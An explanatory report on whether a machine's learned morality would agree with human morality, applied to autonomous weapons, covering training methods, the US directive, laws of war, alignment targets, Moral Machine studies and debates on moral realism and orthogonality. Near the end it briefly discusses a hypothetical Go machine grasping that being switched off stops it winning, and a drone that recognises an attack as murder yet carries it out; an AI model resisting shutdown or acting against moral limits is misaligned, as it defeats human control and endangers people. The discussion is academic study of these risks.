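# Whether a Machine's Learned Morality Would Agree with Human Morality, and What Follows for Autonomous Weapons

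## Machines that learn moral judgment, and weapons that learn

Machine ethics is the study of whether machines can make moral decisions and how engineers might build ones that do. The older method is to write moral rules into a program. The newer method is learning, in which engineers supply examples, scores or human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its behavior fits them. In this report, a learner is a system built this way, and its learned morality is the pattern of moral verdicts and choices it shows after training, whether or not it understands them. Nobody has settled whether a learned morality would agree with human morality, or whether anyone could guarantee that it would, and in a weapon a disagreement can kill people.

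Suppose an armed drone is trained on several thousand recorded attacks, each labeled right or wrong by military lawyers. On recordings held back for testing, its answers nearly always match the lawyers'. In the field, its camera picks up a person holding a knife over a wounded soldier. The person is a medic cutting away the soldier's uniform, and none of the recordings showed anything like this. The drone's software will still produce an answer, because a trained network produces an output for any image, but no lawyer has labeled this one. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, used the example of the medic to argue against robots that follow rules. A robot would need to know a great deal about context, exceptions and human psychology to recognize that the knife is no threat. Learning from examples is one way to supply such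 knowledge, but it is unclear how far that knowledge extends beyond the examples.

### How a machine learns

Most learners today are artificial neural networks. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, describe the basic design. Input nodes take in features of the data, hidden layers process them, and output nodes give the response. Every connection between nodes carries a numerical weight. In learning from labeled examples, a person attaches the correct answer to each input, and the algorithm nudges the weights until the outputs come close to the answers. Write f(x; w) for the network's output on input x with weights w, and y for the label. Training then looks for weights that make the total error small:

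E(w) = Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here ℓ measures how far an output is from its label, and the sum covers only the training examples. The medic's case is not one of them, so training on other cases set the weights that produce the drone's answer about the medic.

A system that learns from rewards tries an action, receives a reward (a numerical score), and shifts toward actions that bring a higher total over time. It needs no list of correct answers, but a designer who wants it to learn morality has to write a scoring rule for morality. Lin and colleagues saw this difficulty in a related technique, in which engineers breed successive generations of programs and keep the best performers. They noted that someone must define "most moral" without circularity and in terms that a computer can calculate.

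A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of human writing. That writing is full of praise, blame, excuses and legal argument, so a model that predicts it well also learns how people talk about right and wrong. Developers usually train the model further on chosen answers, which serve as labeled examples, and on scores for its replies, which serve as rewards. The use of such models in weapons is already disputed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) mentions a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the company Anthropic over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

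A frozen system is a learner whose training ends before deployment, so its weights no longer change. Field learning is learning that continues after deployment. Vallor and Bekey give the example of a driverless car. Engineers train its network in simulation, then in a real car under controlled conditions. Once it seems reliable enough, they may let the fine-tuning continue "in the wild", where the car may encounter loose dogs and drunk drivers. Vallor and Bekey also ask whether a robot medic should be free to keep learning while treating victims of a real earthquake.

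Testers of a frozen system examine the same weights that will be used in the field, whereas a system that learns in the field may have different weights a month after passing its test. Many developers combine the two approaches by freezing a system, gathering data from its use, retraining it at base and sending out a new version, which testers can examine before release. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American military, fits that pattern. It requires new testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It is hard to see when a weapon that changes during a mission would undergo that testing.

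But freezing a system does not make it predictable. Vallor and Bekey call odd, unforeseen outputs a rare but "virtually ineradicable possibility" even in the best-trained networks. Their example is IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. They write that arming a self-learning robot carries far greater risk than letting one patrol a shopping mall.

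### Rules from above, learning from below

Lin and colleagues classify the ways to give a machine morality by where its standards come from. In a top-down design, engineers start from a stated ethical theory, work out what a computer would need to apply it, and build that. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns its standards from experience, roughly as a child does. A hybrid design combines fixed rules with learning.

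Rules appeal to a military, which already runs on written law and orders, but they have long-known problems. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out most uses of a weapon. The law can also fail to prevent the harm it forbids. A clever criminal could have one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it, without any of them knowing that it was harming anyone. Replacing the rules with a single principle, such as the utilitarian demand for the greatest good of the greatest number, is also difficult, because no machine can forecast all the effects of every option in the time it has. Lin and colleagues find that top-down theories tend to set goals that are either too vague to apply without dispute or too rigid to suit a new situation.

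They object that bottom-up learning leaves the designer "not knowing which goals to use for evaluating choices and actions" once circumstances change. A bottom-up system does best with one clear goal. Suppose rewards have trained a drone to destroy rocket launchers and to avoid firing on civilians, and in every exercise the launchers stood in open country. Then a crew parks a launcher beside a clinic and prepares to fire on a town. The two habits now conflict, and the training never established which should take priority in such a case. A rule-following machine might also do something terrible here, but its engineers could find the rule responsible. Learned patterns, as the 2008 report points out, don't explain why the system chose as it did.

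Parts of that report are out of date. It described the learning techniques of its day as too rudimentary for a moral education, but a language model can now discuss the launcher and the clinic at length. The objection about goals mostly still holds, because a more capable learner gets better at whatever its training rewarded, and skill alone does not determine which goal should take priority.

Lin and colleagues prefer the hybrid because, they argue, people also get some rules from evolution and learn the rest from their upbringing and the company they keep. They draw on virtue ethics, the view that morality lies in an agent's character more than in rules for its acts. On this view, a good military robot would be fierce toward enemies, helpful to allies and reliable at telling them apart. For the foreseeable future, they would settle for a robot with a "virtuous partial character", which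 would follow the laws of war in place of a full morality. Commanders would send it only where that partial character is adequate.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive sets fixed limits of this kind on a weapon, whatever software it runs. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Limits on time and place are easy to write as rules. "Never fire on civilians" is much harder, because in a hybrid a learned component must classify each person as a civilian or not, and the rule protects only the civilians whom that component classifies correctly.

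### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor gives a scale for how much ethics a machine contains, which is a separate matter from how the ethics got there. His examples, such as a digital watch and a cash machine, are peaceful, but each kind of robot has a real or imagined counterpart among weapons.

- An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A land mine qualifies, since it explodes under a soldier and a farmer alike.
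- An implicit ethical agent has a moral precaution built into its design, as a cash machine checks the balance before it pays out. A mine that disarms itself after thirty days is an implicit ethical agent.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable course when principles conflict. A drone of this kind would register the clinic beside the launcher, weigh the patients against the people of the town, and fire or hold fire on that basis.
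- A full ethical agent has, besides, the features people usually credit to each other: consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. The weapon version would be a robot soldier that could deserve blame for a massacre. It exists only in fiction.

Machines that learn are hard to place on this scale. A drone trained to hold fire when it sees a red cross may be only an implicit agent, like the self-disarming mine, even though its precaution comes from training and the mine's comes from a timer. If the training covers ten thousand kinds of scene, the drone begins to look like an explicit agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference between the two may sometimes be only one of degree, and that training a neural network might produce an explicit agent. For Moor, explicit agents act *from* ethics and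 not merely *according to* it. This difference doesn't matter to a civilian under the drone, who needs only that it behave correctly, but anyone who has to predict its behavior in an untested scene has reason to care, since a system that works from principles can apply them to the new case.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the weaker "agents" on Moor's scale are not agents. If so, no weapon now imaginable could be morally responsible for an attack, and the responsibility would lie entirely with the people who built and deployed it. The scale could still classify machines by what they can process, but it would need a word other than "agent".

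### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. This definition closely follows the American directive of January 2023, which defines such a weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. States have not agreed on a definition in their international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

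Weapons range from full human control to none after launch:

| Level | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Controls the craft from a distance and decides when to fire | The Predator drone |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets; the weapon may track it and home in | The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 |
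| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack that the weapon has begun | A ship's defenses, set to shoot down incoming missiles |
| Fully autonomous | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s |

The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they too can pick targets on their own. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons have killed people in Ukraine.

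A weapon's place in the table depends on what it is permitted to do as well as what it can do. Anduril, an American defense company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security infers from such cases that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. The boundary of the semi-autonomous class is also imprecise. The directive allows such a weapon to attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but explicitly excludes a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at a formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one at a time, it is unclear whether a person has still chosen the targets.

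Autonomy and learning are separate properties of a weapon. A weapon like the Harpy can be autonomous without learning, because homing in on a radar signal takes no learned judgment. A remotely piloted drone may use a trained network to sharpen the pilot's image without the network selecting any targets. Learned morality becomes a matter of life and death when a trained network picks the target and no person checks its choice.

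### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The laws of war are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, and three of them bear most directly on such a weapon. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify their targets and spare civilians. Each military adds its own rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how its units may use force in a given mission.

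The law protects medical personnel as well as civilians, so the legal answer is clear in the case of the drone above the medic. Other cases have no clear legal answer for a trainer to copy. Lin and colleagues, working from just-war theory, take proportionality to mean using no more force than the goal requires, so an army may clear a hillside with artillery but not with a nuclear weapon. They could easily imagine a robot meeting that standard at least as well as a person, and thought that telling fighters from civilians might be harder. But the legal test of proportionality weighs civilian lives against military advantage, and the law sets no rule for how much advantage justifies a given number of civilian deaths.

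The requirement to take precautions has a similar gap. The just-war theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must reduce the risk to civilians even if this means accepting some risk themselves. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could meet that demand better than people because they have no lives of their own to protect. But Lin and colleagues find no clear answer in Walzer's principle to how close a soldier must go to the target. Whoever labels the training examples has to settle such questions case by case, and an equally conscientious second labeler may settle them differently.

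## What it would mean for a machine's morality to agree with ours

If two conscientious lawyers label the same recorded attack differently, a drone trained on the recordings cannot agree with both. Even when every lawyer gives the same label, the drone can agree with them in some senses but not in others.

### Four kinds of agreement

Agreement in verdicts is the easiest kind to measure. Testers show the machine and a group of people the same cases and count how often the answers match. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that existing tests of language models concentrate on verdicts, and *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) warns that such tests may miss the reasoning behind an answer. *Discerning What Matters* also objects that the tests rely on prepackaged scenarios with the morally important features already highlighted, and do too little to check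 whether a model notices when it needs more information. A drone above a battlefield has to find those features itself, and when a scene is unclear, the right response is often to look again before deciding.

Agreement in reasons is more demanding. Suppose every hospital in the drone's training recordings had a large parking lot, and the drone learned to spare buildings with large parking lots. It would match the lawyers perfectly on those recordings, but it would bomb a hospital in a crowded old town that had no such lot. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral performance" for producing morally appropriate outputs, and "moral competence" for producing them because of morally relevant considerations. The paper treats competence as critical for predicting what a model will do. The drone lacks that competence, so its performance on the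 recordings is a poor guide to how it would treat the old-town hospital.

People who agree on a moral question don't always share reasons. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, and others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state. Both groups are still responding to something about the person who might be harmed, so their conduct is likely to match across a wide range of cases. We would not have that reason to expect a match from a machine whose judgments depended on an incidental detail, such as a parking lot.

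A machine can also respond to the right considerations and balance them differently. Suppose the lawyers and the drone both compare an attack's military advantage, a, with the number of civilians it would probably kill, c, and approve the attack only when

a > k·c

The number k sets how much each civilian life counts, on an invented scale. Let k be 5 for the lawyers and 2 for the drone, and take a target worth 10. Both approve the attack if it would kill one civilian and refuse if it would kill five or more. If it would kill two, three or four, the lawyers refuse and the drone fires. A test using only clear cases, in which the attack would kill no civilians or dozens, would not reveal this difference.

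Some people would reject the formula whatever the value of k, because they hold that no military advantage can outweigh a prisoner's right not to be shot. Gabriel suggests that machines trained to maximize a reward may be easier to align with moral theories that also maximize something, such as utilitarianism, than with theories based on such rights.

Finally, a machine may share people's verdicts, reasons and weights in every case so far and still disagree with them in a new one. Suppose the drone holds fire on soldiers who surrender, and every surrender in its training involved a white flag or raised hands. Then a soldier lays down his rifle and holds up a phone with "I surrender" on the screen. Nearly any person would understand him, but the drone might not recognize that he is surrendering, even though it gives surrender the same weight that the lawyers do. New cases like this keep arising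 in war because each side keeps changing its equipment and tactics.

### One order to attack, six standards

"Agrees with us" also leaves open which of our wishes, interests or beliefs a machine should match. Researchers use "value alignment" to mean making machines act in line with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on the subject and found that definitions varied widely, were often shallow, and were missing from some papers. Gabriel distinguishes six things a machine could align with, and these can differ even in a single attack.

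*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) includes a survey scenario that suits this question. A commander orders an armed autonomous drone to protect a military convoy carrying supplies to a camp near Mosul in Iraq. The drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed. The vehicle carries four people with large weapon-shaped objects, and the driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road. To make the test sharper, suppose the commander's order was to destroy any vehicle that approached the convoy at speed.

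- Instructions: the drone does what the commander tells it to do. It fires. It would also fire on an ambulance speeding toward the convoy, since the order covers any vehicle. Gabriel's warning about literal obedience is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.
- Expressed intentions: the drone does what the commander means. It spares the ambulance, because the commander wanted to stop attackers. But the commander may have formed no intention at all about children by the road, and the drone has no time to ask. And if the commander does intend a massacre, a drone aligned with that intention carries it out.
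- Revealed preferences: the drone works out what the commander wants from past behavior. Suppose the commander approved three earlier strikes that killed children. That record fits a commander who gives children little weight, and equally one who never knew they were there. Gabriel notes that many different goals can explain the same behavior, and that emergencies are too rare to leave much behavior to learn from.
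- Informed preferences: the drone does what the commander would want if rational and fully informed. Many commanders, told about the children, would rather halt the convoy or fire a warning shot. But Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, observes that full information is compatible with any goal. A commander who cared nothing for the children would still want the vehicle destroyed.
- Interests: the drone does what is objectively good for people. The soldiers in the convoy have an interest in staying alive, and so do the children. Knowing what is good for each of them does not settle how to trade one against another. Gabriel adds that serving a whole society's interest can be wrong, as when it punishes an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence.
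- Values: the drone does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. It might obey the order only when nothing milder would protect the convoy and the likely harm to bystanders is not excessive. Whether it fires then depends on whose idea of "excessive" it has learned, and the commander's country and the children's village may have different ones.

Gabriel favors the last of these, mainly because moral principles can combine an operator's directions with limits on what the operator may ask for. For a weapon, someone must also decide how morality ranks against law and orders. Someone still has to choose the principles. Gabriel argues that training a machine on human conduct does not avoid this choice, because somebody must decide whose conduct to include in the data and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. The people who are included can also be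 mistaken.

### How much people disagree

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured human disagreement on a very large scale. Visitors to its website decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of characters and spared another. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was entirely random and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Three more factors varied at random, for a total of nine: whether sparing a group required a swerve, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

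The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* reports that about two million people took part. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Even these were far from unanimous. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing older ones. Since a choice between the two groups saves one and kills the other, roughly one decision in four favored the old.

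Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, along with France and some places under French influence. The clusters differed mostly in how much weight they gave each factor. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young. People in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for women and the fit than others did, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters gave about the same moderate weight to whether a pedestrian was crossing legally.

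Some of the differences were related to local conditions. People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. A machine trained on one country's answers could learn these preferences and apply them in another.

The visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. The dilemmas also assumed certainty about who was a child and who would die, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is technologically unrealistic. That certainty helped isolate disagreement about values, but a drone's operators would often disagree about the facts as well, such as whether an object is a rifle or a shovel.

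A later study found that countries shared an order of preference despite their different weights. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) tested 70,000 people on three versions of the trolley problem, in which one death can save five workers from a runaway trolley. In the first, a person diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. In the second, the diverted trolley would loop back to the five if one worker's body did not stop it. In the third, the person pushes a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. On average across countries, 81% accepted the first sacrifice, 72% the second and 51% the third. The order was the same in every country, but the levels of acceptance differed a good deal. Americans, for example, were much more willing to make the sacrifice than people in China or Japan. A machine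 could learn the shared order and still have no single answer to how reluctant it should be to kill one person to save five.

### The same attack with and without an operator

People also judge an identical attack differently depending on what carried it out. Verdiesen and colleagues wrote three versions of their convoy scenario, and the same nine people died in each. In one, a human operated the drone. In another, the drone was described only as autonomous. In the third, the autonomous drone "independently deliberates" and weighs the pros and cons before attacking. They gave the scenarios to 239 staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defense, 149 of them military, and separately to 294 civilians recruited online. Each respondent read one version and rated statements such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity" from 0 to 100.

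The ministry's staff thought that the human-operated drone showed more respect for human dignity, and they trusted it more. The civilians saw no difference on either point. Both groups supported the human-operated drone more and worried more about the autonomous one, but they rated the attack as equally fair whichever drone had made it. The ministry's staff put more blame on the human-operated drone, while the civilians put more on the autonomous one.

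These samples were small, unrepresentative and mostly Western, and Verdiesen and colleagues did not check that their questions measured the intended values. They concede that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. To reach far more people, Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, had proposed a version of the Moral Machine about weapons, starting with a password-protected trial because the subject was sensitive. Despite these limitations, the ministry's answers raise a difficulty for any standard based on copying people. A drone might fire exactly when a good soldier would, and the soldiers whose judgment it had copied might still object to a machine doing it. Whoever sets the standard has to decide whether a machine should match what people think a soldier ought to do or what they think a machine ought to do.

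### What people share

There is also good evidence of common ground. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' written accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments on seven kinds of behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. They and an independent coder read the relevant paragraphs and recorded whether each behavior appeared as good or bad. Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, among whom stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed that the thief feared no one.

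That is strong evidence against the idea that morality differs completely between cultures. The evidence is weaker for some norms than for others, since the records showed respect for property in 54 of the societies but fair division of disputed resources in only nine. The study also recorded only whether people approved, not how strongly. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the shared values differently, with some putting family ahead of group and others doing the reverse. In some places the duty of revenge was overwhelming, while in others the wish to keep the group together overrode it.

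In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that morality covers more than cooperation. His simplest example is a visitor who punches a stranger in the face, which would be condemned anywhere in the world. None of the seven norms directly forbids harming a stranger, the prohibition that matters most to a civilian under a drone. The norm of helping one's group can even favor such harm, since Curry and colleagues counted going to war to defend the group as an example of helping it. Two armies can therefore share that norm completely and fight each other because of it, and a drone that had learned it from both would still have no basis for deciding whom to shoot.

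### Why the mix of cases matters

People in these studies often value the same things but disagree about how much each one counts. Cases are therefore easy when every consideration favors the same answer and hard when they conflict. A machine's overall score depends on how many of each the test contains.

Take a test of 1,000 cases, 900 easy and 100 hard. A machine matches the human majority on 98% of the easy cases, which is 882, and on 50% of the hard ones, which is 50. Its score is 932 out of 1,000, or 93.2%. Now reverse the mix, as a war might, with fighters mingling among civilians and cameras half blind with smoke. The machine matches the majority on 98 of the 100 easy cases and 450 of the 900 hard ones, and its score drops to 54.8%, although nothing about the machine has changed. If e is the share of easy cases, then

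score = 0.98e + 0.50(1 − e) = 0.50 + 0.48e

Every ten-point shift from easy cases to hard ones therefore lowers agreement by 4.8 points. To interpret "93.2% agreement" on a data sheet, a reader needs to know e for the test and have some idea of e for the battlefield.

The machine's 50% on hard cases is no better than a coin toss if each case has two possible answers. But hard cases are hard partly because people disagree on them. If people split 55 to 45 on each one, a person picked at random matches the majority only 55% of the time, five points more than the machine. A fairer report would score easy and hard cases separately and show how often people agree with one another on each kind.

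Sometimes the majority has no consistent preference for a machine to match. Suppose three officers are watching the vehicle approach the convoy. The first would prefer to hold fire, then to fire a warning shot, then to attack. The second would prefer to warn, then to attack, then to hold fire. The third would prefer to attack, then to hold fire, then to warn, because a warning shot would only give away the drone's position. Two of the three prefer holding fire to warning, two prefer warning to attacking, and two prefer attacking to holding fire, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. Gabriel cites a series of theorems, beginning with Condorcet's work on voting and extended by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which show that no rule for combining individual rankings can avoid every such defect.

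### Agreement now and agreement on reflection

Even a clear majority can be wrong. Suppose the lawyers who labeled the drone's training recordings tended to mark men carrying long objects at dawn as fighters, and investigators who later visited the sites found that most were farmers on their way to the fields. A drone that had learned to use other signs, such as the shape of the tools, and classed the men as civilians would score lower against the original labels. Its classifications would disagree with what the lawyers believed when they labeled the recordings, but would agree with what they would believe on reflection if the investigators' evidence would lead them to change their labels.

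The example of the farmers concerns a matter of fact, and moral errors are harder to establish. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young, but a German government commission had ruled in 2017 that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by age. A car that followed the German rule would fail a test of agreement with the visitors. Defenders of the rule might answer that the visitors would change their minds if they thought hard about ranking lives by age, though they might not. Awad and colleagues argue only that policymakers who reject the public's preference will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time such a car sacrifices a child.

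Reflection is a difficult standard to apply because nobody can look up what people would believe after reflecting. A manufacturer could therefore pass off any malfunction as an insight that the public has yet to reach. One check is to show people the machine's evidence and see whether they come to agree with it. That would work well for the farmers but less well for a moral argument, since a persuasive machine could convince people of a bad one. The check also has to happen before deployment or after the attack, because people have no time to reflect at length while a vehicle is closing on a convoy.

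Gabriel also considers the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. In the convoy case, they would choose rules for the drone without knowing whether they were a truck driver or a child beside the road. Gabriel expects that people choosing this way would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control. Neither preference determines the value of k.

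It is also unclear whether reflection would lead everyone to the same moral views. *The Relativistic Car* (2021) contrasts two views of an act that one culture believes is right and another believes is wrong. A relativist holds that the act is right for members of the first culture and wrong for members of the second, while a universalist holds that it is either right for both or wrong for both, so one culture must be mistaken. A universalist can therefore hope for a machine that corrects everyone's moral errors, but a relativist would expect a weapon used by one culture against another to be subject to two standards at once, neither of them mistaken.

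Gabriel tries to avoid having to settle which moral theory is true. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everybody else by evidence and reason, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel would look for principles that people with different outlooks could each accept for their own reasons. Protection from physical violence is a promising candidate, with support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But Gabriel grants that rights of this kind rule out some acts and give no guidance on many others. They would forbid the drone to target the children beside the road, but would not settle whether it may hit the vehicle when the children are close enough to be killed.

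## Whether a learner would arrive at human morality by itself

Gabriel looks for shared principles because even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everybody else of it. A capable enough machine might be easier to convince. People who have never met agree that seven and five make twelve, because each of them can work it out. If moral questions have answers of that kind, a machine might work them out too, and nobody would have to choose its values. The argument needs four premises:

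1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
2. A good enough learner would find those truths.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them.
4. Human morality roughly matches them.

If all four hold, a learned morality should end up close to ours. If any fails, this argument gives no reason to expect agreement, although there may be other reasons. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the first three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they all hold.

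Specialists are divided. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among those who study the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings a reason or some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. These figures suggest that most specialists would reject at least one view the argument needs, though the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

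### Hive bees and the Darwinian dilemma

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. But he did not think this conscience would be the same as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

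The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would aspire to a milder way of controlling its population. This is an example of the convergence argument, since it assumes that the bee's morals would improve as its thinking did. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had controlled their populations by killing infant girls. His objection is weakened by the fact that many people have since come to condemn infanticide, much as Sidgwick would have predicted. But those people started with human sympathies, and it is unclear what would lead a bee to make the same change.

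Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this kind of worry into an argument against realism. The argument starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would soon die. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that a kindness deserves a kindness in return, and hardly anyone thinks the reverse. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent them for it. The influence is indirect, because selection shaped basic tendencies, some of which we seem to share with chimpanzees, and culture and reflection then built on them.

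A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truths. If they are unrelated, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might land there, but only by luck. Realists can answer that reflection corrects our course. Street replies that reflection always tests some value judgments against others, so if those judgments are unreliable as a whole, reflection is too.

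Suppose instead that there is a relation, because ancestors who could grasp moral truths survived better. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that there is a better one. Thinking that one should return favors helped our ancestors because it got them to return favors, much as a reflex helps by pulling a hand off a hot surface. The judgment would have helped just as much if it were false, so its truth adds nothing to the explanation.

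The dilemma weakens the convergence argument either way. A realist who denies any relation between evolution and moral truth has to give up the premise that human morality roughly matches the moral truths. Street finds that result too skeptical to believe, and anyone who agrees has to give up the independent truths instead. Keeping both would require a relation between evolution and moral truth.

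Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends such a relation and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues by cases, which can be illustrated with the claim that pain is usually bad. If the claim is true, then evolution, by making animals avoid pain, also happened to push them toward a truth. If it is false, then people who believe it are mistaken, and a realist can say so. Skarsaune concludes that either way the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had. Even if that is right, it only removes an objection. Anyone who expects machines to converge on human morality also needs a positive reason to think that our morality is close to the truth.

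If there are no independent moral truths, a machine could still come to agree with us, but not by discovering such truths. On one antirealist view that Street describes, what a person has reason to do depends on what they would judge after thoroughly reflecting on their own values. A machine that started from different values could then reflect just as carefully and reach different conclusions without making a mistake.

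### Whether a learner would find the truths

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives the best reason to think that a very capable machine would discover moral truths if there are any. Writers who fear superintelligence usually define it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, and thinking about ethics is one of those domains. People can reconsider their goals, sometimes on moral grounds, so such a machine should be able to do the same.

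Müller and Cannon imagine a machine that is superhuman at the board game Go. People who warn about such machines readily suppose that it could realize it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that it could realize keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström answers that being able to consider a claim differs from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means only "wins more games" to the Go machine, then the claim that keeping promises is better is false, and intelligence would keep the machine from believing it. If "better" has an objective meaning, the machine could presumably work out the truth. So this reply depends on whether realism is true and cannot show that realism is false.

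A drone that predicts where its missile will land gets a correction every time the missile lands somewhere else. When it misjudges whether the civilian deaths were excessive, the correction has to come from people, because no physical result shows the mistake. The drone therefore gets better at predicting people's verdicts. It could learn to predict them well without getting any closer to a moral truth that people had missed.

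### Knowing what is right without doing it

Even if the machine finds the moral truths, it might not act on them. Bostrom (2012) states the general idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

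David Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis. He held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a drone could correctly classify an attack as murder and still carry it out if none of its goals counted against murder.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right, though. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its workings might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom adds that even if every fully rational agent would grasp and obey the moral facts, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational.

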